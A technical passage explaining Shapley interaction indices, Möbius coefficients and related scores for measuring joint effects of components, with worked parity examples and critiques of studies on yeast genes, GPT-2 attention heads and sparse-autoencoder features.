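Kaufman and colleagues tested joint effects for significance in their yeast study, using Möbius coefficients instead of pair indices. The players were five DNA-repair genes, and v was the yeast's survival after ultraviolet radiation, with normal yeast scoring 1. They had measured 21 of the 32 coalitions and predicted the values of the rest. They tested whether each coefficient differed from zero, then discarded any that were significant but small.

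Six coefficients remained, and all of them involve the gene RAD18.

| Genes in the set | Möbius coefficient |
|---|---|
| RAD18, REV3 | 0.26 |
| RAD18, RAD24 | 0.17 |
| RAD18, ELG1 | 0.12 |
| RAD18, REV3, RAD24 | 0.20 |
| RAD18, REV3, ELG1 | 0.15 |
| RAD18, RAD24, ELG1 | 0.10 |

In this simplified model, the index for RAD18 and REV3 is 0.26 + (0.20 + 0.15)/2, or about 0.44. REV3 does nothing without RAD18, so the positive index reflects real dependence.

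The fifth gene, CTF18, is missing from the table, so all its interactions in the simplified model are zero. Yet it accounts for 4% of the total Shapley value in the full data, because it has small effects in many sets of genes. Testing coefficients one at a time can discard such effects, which may add up to a noticeable part of a Shapley value or a pair index.

### Artificial networks

Researchers can run any coalition they choose in an artificial network, so they do not need predicted scores. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006), by the group that had introduced the method, applied it to simulated agents controlled by evolved neural networks. With sampled orderings and predicted scores, the group could analyse networks of up to 100 neural elements.

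Fakhar and Hilgetag used the merged-element definition on their Space Invaders network, which had 19 neurons. The strongest synergy was between two connections to neuron 0, the output for "no action". One is a loop from neuron 0 to itself, and the other comes from an input neuron numbered −4. The input connection drives neuron 0, while the loop inhibits it, which keeps it from dominating the other actions. Cutting the loop alone leaves neuron 0 overactive, so the agent mostly does nothing and its score collapses. Cutting the input connection alone does no harm, and cutting both restores normal play, much as a second lesion can restore a cat's vision.

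With everything else intact, the second difference of these two connections is positive and about equal to the points lost by cutting the loop alone. The network plays about as well with neither connection as with both, so the positive value does not show that they work together to score points. The loop only prevents damage that the input would otherwise cause. Fakhar and Hilgetag call the arrangement costly because evolution could have removed the input.

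The researchers looked for other pairs of this kind by checking whether a connection's Shapley value was negative when its partner was ablated and positive when its partner was intact. They found many, mostly among synergistic pairs. They tested the significance of only the single contributions. They ran the evolution 32 times but lesioned only the network with the highest score, so we don't know whether the other 31 contained similar pairs.

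Dixit and colleagues applied the method to much larger systems, but measured only single contributions and left pair interactions to future work. They studied experts in Mixtral, neurons in small networks, and filters in a generative adversarial network that produces images. They trained the small networks ten times, which shows how much a result depends on one training run, and used 1,000 sampled orderings for Mixtral. They give no confidence intervals or significance tests for the contributions. Extending this work to pairs would be difficult because Mixtral's 256 experts form 32,640 pairs.

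Their main innovation is to calculate a unit's contribution to each part of the output, such as each pixel of an image, instead of a single number for the unit. The same could be done for pairs without extra lesions, because the scores for each pixel define a separate game. Each pair would then have thousands of indices, some of them large by chance, so a significance test would have to correct for multiple comparisons.

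## Three-way parity: when a pair score reflects a third component

The parity (XOR) of three bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. If each bit is a fair coin toss, knowing two of them doesn't help predict the parity, because the third is equally likely to change it or leave it the same. The bits have a joint effect only when all three are taken together, but the Shapley interaction index still gives every pair a positive score.

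Suppose a network computes the parity of three input bits perfectly. The bits are the components here, though the arithmetic would be the same for three neurons that each carry one bit. The researcher ablates a bit by replacing it with a new coin toss. The expected squared error is 0 when all three bits are intact and ½ otherwise, because ablating any bit makes the output wrong half the time. If v is the reduction in error compared with the fully ablated network, v is ½ for the full coalition and 0 for the other seven. For every pair, the second difference is therefore 0 when the third bit is ablated and ½ when it is intact.

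- Without the third bit: 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0
- With the third bit: ½ − 0 − 0 + 0 = ½

The index is the average, ¼. The Möbius form gives the same answer because its only nonzero coefficient is the ½ for all three bits, and half of that counts towards each pair. Extra inputs that the network ignores do not change the index.

The numbers depend on how the researcher handles the coin tosses. If she averages the output over them before calculating the error, the output is 0.5 whenever a bit is missing, the error is ¼ and the index falls to ⅛. If she always replaces an ablated bit with 0, the index averaged over the eight possible inputs is still ¼, but only one input contributes to it. For the first two bits, that input is 1, 1, 0, where the index is 2. A sign-flip test across inputs would then be almost useless, because the other seven values are zero and flipping their signs changes nothing.

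With this replacement, the effect isn't purely three-way on every input either. On the input 1, 1, 1, each pair has a Möbius coefficient of −2 and the triple has one of 4. The coefficients depend on the replacement values, and Ren and colleagues use this by searching for values that concentrate a network's output in fewer coefficients.

### Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap

Two newer indices require the researcher to choose a highest order, which is the size of the largest sets that get a score. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) gives every set below the highest order its own Möbius coefficient as a score. The scores of sets at the highest order also include the effects of larger sets. If the highest order is two, a pair's score is its average second difference over all orderings of the components. For each ordering, the researcher calculates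 the second difference while leaving intact every component that comes before both members of the pair.

The Shapley interaction index treats the pair as one unit in the ordering, so the third bit comes before the pair in half of the orderings. Shapley-Taylor orders all three bits separately, so the third bit comes before both members of the pair in only a third of the orderings, and the pair's score is ⅓ × ½ = ⅙. This divides the three-way effect of ½ equally among the three pairs. If the highest order is three instead of two, the triple gets its own score of ½ and each pair gets 0.

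Faith-Shap instead fits scores that predict v, where the prediction for a coalition is the sum of the scores of all the sets inside it. The predictions must be exact for the empty and full coalitions, and weighted least squares makes them as close as possible for the rest. This gives the Shapley values when the highest order is one. When it is two, each bit gets −1/12 and each pair gets ¼. These scores predict −1/12 for one intact bit and 1/12 for two, but the true value is 0 in both cases. The Shapley-Taylor scores are exact for one bit but predict ⅙ for two, and their total squared error is twice as large.

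| Index | Highest order | Each bit | Each pair | All three bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value and interaction index | Any | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2 | 0 | 1/6 | No score |
| Shapley-Taylor | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Faith-Shap | 2 | −1/12 | 1/4 | No score |
| Faith-Shap | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Both newer indices give up the recursion axiom so that all their scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), which is ½ here. The three pair indices alone add up to ¾. Dhamdhere and colleagues regard this as inflation and point out that it gets worse for larger sets, since a joint effect of n components produces pair indices that add up to n/2 times the effect. However, Shapley values already divide up the total, and the pair index instead measures how much one component's Shapley value depends on the other component.

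Shapley-Taylor keeps larger effects out of the scores below the highest order, but those scores reflect only what happens when everything else is ablated. *Faith-Shap* illustrates this drawback with an example of 11 people who can form teams. One person alone achieves nothing. In a team of two or more, each member adds 1 and each pair of members subtracts 0.1. With a highest order of two, Shapley-Taylor gives each pair +0.1 and Faith-Shap gives it −0.09. The second difference is −0.1 in every context with two or more other members, so the Faith-Shap score describes most teams better. The Shapley interaction index is 0 because the two smallest context sizes contribute +1.9 and −1.1, which cancel the −0.1 from each of the other eight sizes.

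### The claim that these indices return zero

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues use parity in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* to argue that signed pair scores are the wrong way to describe interactions. According to their theorem, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap return zero for every pair of the three bits, while the Shapley interaction index returns +¼ or −¼. They conclude that the first two lose the three-way effect and that the third makes it look like pair effects.

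The claim that the pair scores are zero is correct only if the highest order scored is at least three. The proof includes this condition, but the theorem and the abstract omit it. If pairs are the highest order, Shapley-Taylor gives them scores of ⅙ in magnitude and Faith-Shap gives them ¼. If triples are also scored, the pair scores are zero and the effect appears in the triple's score. A researcher would miss the effect only by calculating scores up to order three and then reading only the pairs.

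A simpler cause of the two signs is that Aghilar and colleagues define v as the network's output instead of its reduction in error. The output averages ½ until all three bits are known, then rises to 1 or falls to 0. The pair index is therefore +¼ when the parity is 1 and −¼ when it is 0. By the usual reading of signs, the same three bits would be synergistic on half the inputs and redundant on the other half, and the index would average zero over all inputs. Anyone who measures raw outputs can run into this problem. Measuring the reduction in error avoids it, because an output of 0 can be just as correct as an output of 1.

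### Unique, redundant and synergistic parts

Aghilar and colleagues replace the single score with three. They calculate how much each component reduces the error in every context and define the three scores from these reductions.

- **Unique:** the smallest gain in any context.
- **Redundant:** the gain when everything else is ablated, minus the smallest gain.
- **Synergistic:** the largest gain in any context, minus the gain when everything else is ablated.

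The three parts add up to the largest gain. For each bit in the parity function they are 0, 0 and ½.

In the three-component network from the earlier sections, component a contributes 2 points alone, 0 with b, 2 with c and 3 with both, so its unique, redundant and synergistic parts are 0, 2 and 1. For c, they are 1, 0 and 3. Both components have a Shapley value of 2, so that value alone doesn't distinguish them.

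A pair's synergy score is its largest positive second difference across all contexts, and its redundancy score is the absolute value of its most negative one. Components a and b score 1 for synergy and 2 for redundancy, and these two scores are more informative than their index of −0.5.

But extremes are harder to estimate than averages. In a network with eight components, a pair has 64 second differences. If the pair is separable and the measurements contain independent noise, the largest of these will typically be more than two standard deviations above zero, so the pair will seem synergistic. The smallest will make it seem redundant as well. A sign-flip test can't correct for this, because neither score can be negative. Missing contexts also cause bias. Aghilar and colleagues note that the unique part comes out too high if the researcher hasn't measured the context with the smallest gain.

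### The experiments on trained networks

To test the theorem outside exact arithmetic, Aghilar and colleagues trained five small two-layer networks, each from a different random start, on parity with a fourth input that has no effect. For each pair index, they report the sum of the absolute values of the new scores (unique, pair synergy and pair redundancy) divided by the absolute value of the index. The ratios are about 411 for the Shapley interaction index, 412 for Faith-Shap and 320 for Shapley-Taylor.

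The ratio rises whenever the index is closer to zero, whatever the reason, so a ratio of 411 doesn't show that the new method is 411 times more accurate. For exact parity the ratio should be ½ divided by ¼, or 2, and Aghilar and colleagues don't explain why the trained networks gave a figure 200 times higher. They may have averaged the signed index over inputs, so that +¼ and −¼ cancelled. Or pairs involving the irrelevant input, whose index is close to zero, may dominate the average.

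The ratios also fit poorly with the claim that Faith-Shap gives pairs zero. If it did, and the Shapley interaction index gave them ¼, the two indices' ratios would be far apart, but they are almost equal. Nearly equal ratios would be expected if the highest order were two, where both indices give ¼. But then the Shapley-Taylor ratio should be the highest of the three, and it is the lowest.

The significance test is no more convincing. It checks whether the new synergy and redundancy scores together exceed the absolute value of the index. When the highest order is two, all three indices are weighted averages of second differences, and the new scores are the extremes of those same differences. (Output and error give second differences of the same size when the outputs are 0 or 1.) An average can't be further from zero than the most extreme value, so the test was almost certain to come out positive.

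The reported p-value of 9.31 × 10⁻¹⁰ equals 1/2³⁰, the smallest that this one-sided test can give for 30 values. Five networks with six pairs each would give 30 values, but pairs from the same network are not independent. If each network counted once, the p-value could not fall below 1/32 (about 0.03), which is above the threshold of 0.00625 that Aghilar and colleagues set.

A third experiment tests accuracy more directly, using eight inputs with known roles: a redundant pair, a synergistic pair, an input that acts alone and a triple that works only together. Over five training runs, the estimates correlated with the true roles at 0.98 for the unique part and 0.91 for pair synergy, but at only 0.19 for single-input redundancy and 0.26 for pair redundancy. In the true labels, every pair inside the triple also counts as synergistic, just like the genuine pair, so the high correlation for synergy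 is not evidence that the method can distinguish a pair effect from a three-way effect.

### In defence of the single score

The Shapley interaction index is by definition an average over contexts, so a context with the third bit intact affects the pair's score. The score of ¼ reflects a real dependence, because when the third bit is intact, restoring the first bit helps only if the second is intact too. The pair is not separable, so a researcher who wants to know whether ablating one component changes the contribution of the other should get a nonzero answer. The pair's score of zero under Shapley-Taylor at order three would mislead her unless she also read the score for the triple.

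Aghilar and colleagues are more moderate in their conclusion than in their abstract. In the conclusion, they call signed pair scores "a useful projection, not a complete explanation" and describe the theorem as showing a failure on one particular function. These narrower claims are hard to dispute. A pair index is a summary, and one number can't convey everything that three can. A positive value therefore doesn't prove that two components work together without help from a third.

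Like the pair index, the unique, redundant and synergistic parts can't show whether two components achieve something together without a third. A comparison network could score 0 with at most one component intact, ½ with any two and 1 with all three. Any two of its components then achieve something without the third, which is impossible in the parity network. Yet all these values are the same for both networks.

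| | Parity network | Comparison network |
|---|---|---|
| Score with none or one intact | 0 | 0 |
| Score with any two intact | 0 | 1/2 |
| Score with all three intact | 1/2 | 1 |
| Pair index | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Unique, redundant and synergistic parts of each component | 0, 0, 1/2 | 0, 0, 1/2 |
| Synergy and redundancy scores of each pair | 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 0 |
| p-value, full shuffle | 1 | 1 |
| p-value, residual shuffle | 0.37 | 0.37 |
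| Second difference without the third component | 0 | 1/2 |
| Second difference with the third component | 1/2 | 0 |
| Möbius coefficient of all three | 1/2 | −1/2 |

### Why more shuffles don't help

The p-values in the table are computed from all 70 splits, so a million random shuffles would only approximate them. The parity network has a single nonzero score, so every full shuffle gives an index of +¼ or −¼ and the p-value is 1. The residual shuffle can't distinguish the networks either, because the additive fit leaves the same eight residuals in both, assigned to different coalitions.

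A sign-flip test across prompts can show that the index is above zero, but not why. If the index is close to ¼ on each of eight prompts, the p-value is 0.008 in both networks, and adding prompts lowers it equally. The test uses only one number per prompt, which is already an average over contexts with and without the third component.

To find the source, she has to calculate the pair's second difference separately with the third component ablated and with it intact, then subtract the first from the second for each prompt. With three components, the result is the Möbius coefficient of the triple, which is +½ for parity and −½ for the comparison network. If she measured all eight coalitions on each prompt, she already has the data and can apply a sign-flip test to these differences.

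If each of the eight scores has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the standard error is 2.8σ for the coefficient and 1.4σ for the index. In these two networks, the coefficient is also twice as large as the index, so the same number of prompts is enough for both. To claim that the parity pair has no joint effect without the third bit, she also needs an equivalence test on the first of the two second differences.

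In a larger network, she may not know which third component to look for. A pair among ten components has eight candidates. She can start from the fully ablated network and measure the pair's second difference, first with nothing else intact and then with one candidate restored at a time. This takes 36 coalitions. It would find the third bit of a three-way parity function but would miss four-way parity, where the second difference stays at zero until both other bits are intact.

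Ablating each candidate in turn from the intact network also takes 36 coalitions, and it would identify both missing partners, because removing either one destroys the effect. It can fail when two candidates are duplicates and either is enough. Testing eight candidates requires a stricter threshold, such as 0.05/8 = 0.00625. A two-sided sign-flip test can't reach that with eight prompts, so she needs at least nine.

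## Attention heads in GPT-2 small

OpenAI released GPT-2 small in 2019. It has 124 million parameters and 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Current language models are much larger and more capable, but researchers still used GPT-2 small in 2026 to test methods for studying attention heads, because they know in unusual detail how it performs one task, indirect object identification.

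A typical prompt is "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", and the right answer is "Anna". Researchers usually take v to be the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Anna" minus its raw score for "Tom" and, like log-odds, has no upper limit.

In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads that produce this behaviour and sorted them by role. Researchers call such a set a circuit.

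- **Duplicate-token heads** detect that a name has already appeared.
- **Previous-token heads** copy information about each word to the position after it.
- **Induction heads** use that copied information to detect the same repetition by another route.
- **S-inhibition heads** pass on where the repeated name is, so that later heads ignore it. The S stands for the subject, Tom.
- **Name movers** copy the remaining name to the output.
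- **Negative name movers** push the output towards the wrong name.
- **Backup name movers** contribute when the name movers are ablated.

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers only because they ablated the name movers as a group. They labeled eight heads as backups because each belonged to no other group and had a direct effect on the output that exceeded 2% after the ablation. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers.

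MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris point out that a backup is an interaction between heads, and that Wang and colleagues showed it existed without measuring it explicitly. They also suggest a check that takes little compute, which is to compare the loss from ablating a whole group of heads with the sum of the losses from ablating each head separately. If the two differ, some of the heads interact, but the check can't identify which ones. Heads may also interact when the two match, because their interactions can cancel.

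### All coalitions of ten heads

In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar and colleagues chose ten heads from the circuit and measured every coalition of them. The ten were three name movers, four S-inhibition heads, and one head each from the induction, duplicate-token and previous-token groups. They replaced each ablated head's output with its mean over 30 sentences in which no name is repeated.

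Ten heads have 1,024 coalitions. For each coalition, Aghilar and colleagues averaged the logit difference over 30 prompts. They repeated this with five random seeds, using a new sample of prompts for each. In total, this took about 21 minutes on a single processor.

Each pair has 256 contexts, one for every combination of the other eight heads. The researchers kept only the extremes of each pair's second differences, as a synergy score and a redundancy score, as they did in their work on parity. The table gives averages over the five seeds for some of the role combinations, with the range in which the average Shapley interaction index must lie.

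| Roles | Pairs | Synergy score | Redundancy score | Range for the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 | −0.003 to 0.383 |
| Induction and previous-token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 | 0 to 0.282 |
| Two name movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 | −0.165 to 0.272 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 | 0 to 0.266 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 | −0.039 to 0.200 |
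| Duplicate-token and induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 | −0.226 to 0 |

The results at the top and bottom of the table fit the known circuit. An S-inhibition head can pass on the position of a repeated name only if an earlier head has detected the repetition, so it works together with the induction head. The duplicate-token head and the induction head both detect repetition, so each is less useful when the other is present.

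Other claims fit the numbers less well. Aghilar and colleagues report that heads with the same role were mainly redundant, as they had predicted, but synergy exceeds redundancy on average for both the name movers and the S-inhibition heads. They also name induction head 5.5 (layer 5, head 5, counting from zero) and S-inhibition head 7.3 as the most synergistic pair, with a synergy score 0.193 above its redundancy score. This can't be right if the average difference for head 5.5 and the four S-inhibition heads is 0.380, because at least one pair must have a difference at least that large.

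They then extended the analysis to all 26 heads of the circuit. Induction and S-inhibition heads were again mostly synergistic, with average scores of 0.475 for synergy and 0.045 for redundancy. Duplicate-token and induction heads now showed both synergy (0.198) and redundancy (0.244) over 12 pairs.

The average synergy score for the same six pairs of S-inhibition heads fell from 0.200 in the ten-head study to 0.148 in the 26-head study, which suggests that the larger study missed some extremes. Every context in the ten-head study is also a context in the 26-head study, so an exact maximum could not fall if the prompts were the same. With 26 heads there are about 67 million coalitions, and the researchers probably measured only a sample of them.

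### From extremes to the index

The Shapley interaction index averages the same second differences, with equal weight for each context size. For a pair among ten heads, there are nine sizes, since zero to eight of the other heads can be intact. The contexts with none or all of the others intact therefore have a weight of 1/9 each, while the 70 contexts with four intact have a weight of 1/630 each.

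The extremes can be a poor guide to this average. Duplicate-token head 3.0 and induction head 5.5 have a redundancy score of 0.226 and no synergy, so their index must be negative. The index is −0.226 if their second difference is −0.226 in every context, but only about −0.0004 if that difference is −0.226 in a single context with four other heads intact and zero everywhere else. For the name movers, the extremes don't determine the sign of the index.

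Calculating the index requires the average logit difference for each of the 1,024 coalitions, separately for each seed. Aghilar and colleagues state that they have released their code and results. If these include the coalition values, anyone can calculate all 45 indices without running the model again. Otherwise, repeating the measurements takes little compute.

### What five seeds allow

If a researcher calculates a pair's index for each of the five seeds and applies a sign-flip test, the two-sided p-value can't fall below 2/32, or 0.0625. Therefore, no pair can be significant at the 5% level, however strongly its heads interact.

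If she had predicted the sign before seeing the data, she could use a one-sided test, whose smallest possible p-value is 1/32, or about 0.03. That is low enough for one planned comparison, such as whether pairs with different roles have a higher average index than pairs with the same role. Searching through 45 pairs would require a threshold of about 0.05/45, or 0.0011, which this test can't reach.

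The sign-flip test limits how low the p-value can be, even when the indices are very consistent. If the five indices were 0.29, 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.33, the sign-flip p-value would be 0.0625, but a t-test would give about 0.000002. The t-test can give such a low p-value because it assumes normality. That assumption is more plausible than usual here, since each index is an average over 30 prompts, but five values are too few to check it.

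She could get more observations from the same experiment by treating each prompt as one. The seeds change only the prompts, not GPT-2 small, so she doesn't need to combine 30 prompts into one value. She would need to save the logit difference for each prompt in each coalition, about 154,000 numbers, and calculate an index for each of the 150 prompts. This would require no extra model runs.

The 150 prompts come from a pool of sentence templates, so each template counts as one block. A search through 45 pairs therefore needs at least 11 templates for any pair to be able to reach significance. If the prompts were independent, the minimum p-value would be too small to limit the test. Even with enough templates, the result would apply only to this trained model.

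### The interaction term in activation patching

Activation patching is the standard way to measure the effect of a single head. Researchers run the model on a normal prompt and replace the head's output with its output on a corrupted prompt, a form of resample ablation. They can also run the model on the corrupted prompt and restore the head's normal output. The two procedures often give very different results, and *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) traces the difference to an interaction.

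They used 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each corrupted prompt has the same template as the normal one but uses different names, none of them repeated. The table gives the average effect on the logit difference for some of the heads.

| Head | Role | Loss when removed from the normal run | Gain when restored in the corrupted run | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 0.294 | 2.575 | −2.281 |
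| 9.6 | Name mover | −0.473 | 1.085 | −1.558 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 1.214 | −0.021 | 1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 1.082 | 0.020 | 1.062 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.544 | 0.000 | 0.544 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.451 | 0.001 | 0.451 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.249 | −1.614 | 0.365 |

The interaction is the loss minus the gain. This is the second difference for a game with two players, the head and everything else in the model. With only two players there is a single context, so the second difference is also their Shapley interaction index, and its sign has the usual meaning. "Everything else" includes the feed-forward blocks and the words of the prompt, so this game differs from one in which only heads are players.

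Restoring name mover 9.9 alone is almost enough for the model to produce the right name, but removing it from the normal model lowers the score only slightly. Induction head 5.5 has no effect when restored alone, because other heads must use its output, but removing it from the normal model lowers the score by more than a point.

Neither procedure gives a reliable ranking of the heads. Head 9.9 has the largest gain but ranks 12th out of 144 by loss. Eight of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads fall outside the top 26 by gain. Across all heads, the rank correlation between the two measures is 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium.

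The correlation also depends on the choice of corrupted prompt, and it rose to 0.92 when Vaidvanathan and colleagues only swapped the two names. They prove that the interaction is at most the product of three quantities: how far the corruption moves the head's output, how far it moves the rest of the signal at that point, and how strongly the later computation curves. A mild corruption makes the first two small. If the later computation were linear, the interaction would be zero because the curvature would be zero.

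Curvature also explains a weakness of some benchmarks. Researchers often test their methods on small transformers that a program called Tracr compiles from written code, because the right answer is then known. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component or input in 99 of 129 such models. A method could do well on these models and still fail on a trained network with many interactions.

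Their figures also cast doubt on the ten-head study's claim that heads 10.0, 9.9 and 4.11 are nearly invisible to activation patching. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues removed these heads from the normal model one at a time, the losses were 0.378, 0.294 and 0.451, which put all three among the top 12 heads, so they are easy to detect with the usual kind of patching. Aghilar and colleagues based their claim on single-head scores that were close to zero or negative, but they calculated these scores by restoring each head while the other nine were ablated.

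### Pairs and larger groups

When researchers ablate several heads together, the total loss is the sum of the separate losses plus a correction for every pair and every larger group. For heads A and B, Vaidvanathan and colleagues define the correction as

loss(A and B) − loss(A) − loss(B)

The correction equals the negative of the second difference with all other heads intact, so a positive value means redundancy. The sign is easy to misread because a positive single-head interaction in the same paper means synergy.

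In the three-component network, removing a, b or c alone lowers the score by 3, 3 or 4 points, which sums to 10. Adding the corrections of −1 for a and b, −3 for a and c, −3 for b and c, and +3 for all three gives 6, the actual loss when all three are ablated. The relation between the sign of a group's correction and that of its Möbius coefficient alternates with group size, so each pair's correction has the opposite sign to its second difference, while the triple's correction has the same sign as its Möbius coefficient.

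In the study, ablating the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating just the circuit heads lowered it more on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few unusual prompts can't explain the result.

The 118 heads outside the circuit have opposite effects depending on whether the circuit is intact. Ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is also ablated, because these heads then push the model towards the wrong name. Restoring the circuit therefore changes their contribution from −1.08 to +1.44, a second difference of +2.52. The positive sign reflects partly cooperation and partly the harm that these heads do without the circuit.

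Vaidvanathan and colleagues also paired each of the four S-inhibition heads with each of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads. All 36 second differences are positive, ranging from 0.004 to 0.503. The four for induction head 5.5 average 0.25. This agrees with the ten-head study, where the average maximum over contexts was 0.383, even though the two studies used different ablations.

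The second differences between S-inhibition heads and negative name movers are all negative. For example, negative name mover 10.7 lowers the logit difference by 1.25 when S-inhibition head 8.6 is intact and by 0.62 when 8.6 is ablated, so the second difference is −0.63. The S-inhibition head helps the model but also makes the negative name mover more harmful. These heads do different jobs, even though a negative second difference is usually read as redundancy.

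The backup heads differ from one another more than their name suggests. The table gives each head's contribution before and after Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated all three name movers.

| Backup head | Name movers intact | Name movers ablated | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2 | −0.36 | 0.24 | −0.60 |
| 10.2 | 0.05 | 0.31 | −0.26 |
| 10.6 | 0.18 | 0.27 | −0.10 |
| 11.9 | 0.05 | 0.11 | −0.07 |
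| 10.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Heads 10.2, 10.6 and 11.9 contribute more when the name movers are missing, and head 11.2 changes from harmful to helpful. But heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 hardly change, although they are three of the four backups that resemble name movers. Wang and colleagues selected backups by the size of their effect after the ablation, not by how much it had grown, so they may have included heads that were already contributing before it. They also replaced outputs with averages and measured only direct effects, which could account for some of the difference.

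The same analysis can find redundancy that nobody was looking for. In a task where GPT-2 small completes a range of years, ablating the feed-forward block in layer 1 lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate drops. The excess was 0.194 with resample ablation instead of mean ablation, so it doesn't depend on that choice.

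These pair results have stronger statistical support than those from five seeds. All 44 pairs involving an S-inhibition head have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero, and the widest interval extends 0.032 to either side of the mean. Correcting for 44 comparisons would make the intervals about 1.7 times as wide, and at least 28 pairs would still be significant. However, the intervals are calculated as if the prompts were independent. Many prompts share a template, so the intervals may be too narrow for conclusions about new templates.

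The intervals imply that a second difference varies across prompts with a standard deviation of at most about 0.5. If the index varies as much and the prompts are independent, a test on the 150 prompts of the ten-head study would have an 80% chance of detecting an average index of 0.12 at the 5% level.

A second difference with everything else intact is only one term in the Shapley interaction index, with a weight of 1/9 in a game with ten heads and 1/143 in a game with all 144. The index averages the interaction between two heads over many degrees of damage to the model, so a researcher who wants to know what happens when two heads fail in an otherwise normal model should use this second difference directly.

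### Scores from mutual information

Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, also assigns scores to pairs of heads, but without ablating any heads to obtain them. He ran the models on 500 maths problems and recorded which positions in the text received the most attention from each head. He then calculated the mutual information of each pair of heads in a layer, which measures how much one head's pattern reveals about the other's:

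I(i, j) = H(i) + H(j) − H(i and j)

H is the entropy, which is higher when the patterns vary more from problem to problem. Mutual information is never negative, and Bouchaffra interprets the positive scores as redundancy. If the entropy is the value function, the pair's Möbius coefficient is H(i and j) − H(i) − H(j), which has the opposite sign to the score.

A larger problem is that the scores may not measure anything about the heads. In the first layer of BERT, almost every pair scores 6.215. This is the natural logarithm of 500, the highest entropy that 500 examples can produce, and a head reaches it when its pattern is different on every example. If two heads both do this, their combined pattern is also different on every example. The entropy of each head and their joint entropy are then all 6.215, and so is the mutual information, even if the heads are unrelated.

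A permutation test would reveal this. Shuffling one head's patterns among the 500 problems breaks any real connection with the other head, but all 500 combinations are still different. The mutual information therefore stays at 6.215 after every shuffle, and the p-value is 1.

In the first layer of GPT-2, the scores for pairs of heads range from about 5.4 to 6.2, and the lower scores involve a head with lower entropy. The same ceiling could produce these scores. Bouchaffra also reports that the scores for groups of three heads are all negative, such as −5.403 for heads 0, 1 and 2, and takes this as evidence of redundancy among larger groups. But if heads 0 and 2 each have a different pattern on every problem, the formula gives the negative of head 1's entropy, whether or not the three heads are related.

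He then ablated heads to test whether the scores identify heads the model can do without. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of GPT-2's heads raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 for heads removed at random. This is some evidence that the scores are useful for choosing single heads, but it doesn't test whether the pair scores measure interaction.

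Even with enough data to avoid the ceiling, mutual information would measure something different from the second difference. If two heads attend to the same words but later layers do not use the output of one of them, their mutual information is high and their second difference is zero.

### Comparing signs across studies

Readers can check a study's sign convention by applying its formula to a pair of perfect duplicates, which scores 1 if at least one is intact and 0 if neither is.

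| Measure | Value for two duplicates | Meaning of a positive value |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | −1 | Synergy on average over contexts |
| Synergy score of Aghilar and colleagues | 0 | Synergy in at least one context |
| Redundancy score of Aghilar and colleagues | 1 | Redundancy in at least one context |
| Single-head interaction of Vaidvanathan and colleagues | −1 | Synergy with the rest of the model |
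| Pair correction of Vaidvanathan and colleagues | 1 | Redundancy with all other heads intact |
| Mutual information of Bouchaffra | Depends on attention patterns, not on the score | Statistical dependence, if there are enough examples |

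## Sparse-autoencoder features: sampled coalitions and many pairs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to express the activity of one layer as a sum of features. Each feature is a fixed direction in that activity, and only a few are active on any one input. Researchers train SAEs because features are often easier to interpret than neurons. But one layer can have tens of thousands of features, and 30,000 features form about 450 million pairs. Researchers therefore have to study a few features at a time and sample their coalitions.

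### Sixteen features at a time

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how well the separate effects of features predict their joint effect. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and one position in the text. To ablate a feature, they subtracted its contribution from the layer's activity and left everything else unchanged, including the part that the SAE does not reproduce. The full coalition, in which no feature is ablated, is therefore the original model.

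Ma and colleagues tested Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B on six behaviours, including subject-verb agreement, factual recall and indirect object identification. Sixteen features can form 65,536 coalitions, of which they sampled 384 for each prompt, keeping each feature with probability ½. They fitted an additive model and a pairwise model to 256 of the sampled coalitions and tested both on the other 128. The pairwise model adds an effect for each of the 120 pairs.

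Their main measure is the share of the variance in v that the additive model does not explain. This share is 0.16 in the three-component network from the earlier sections.

With 1,000 prompts for each model and behaviour, the median share of variance that the additive model missed ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so separate effects explained more than 90% of the variance on a typical prompt. The lowest median was for Mistral on indirect object identification, where pairs accounted for 76% of the missed variance. For Gemma on comparing numbers, pairs accounted for only 28%.

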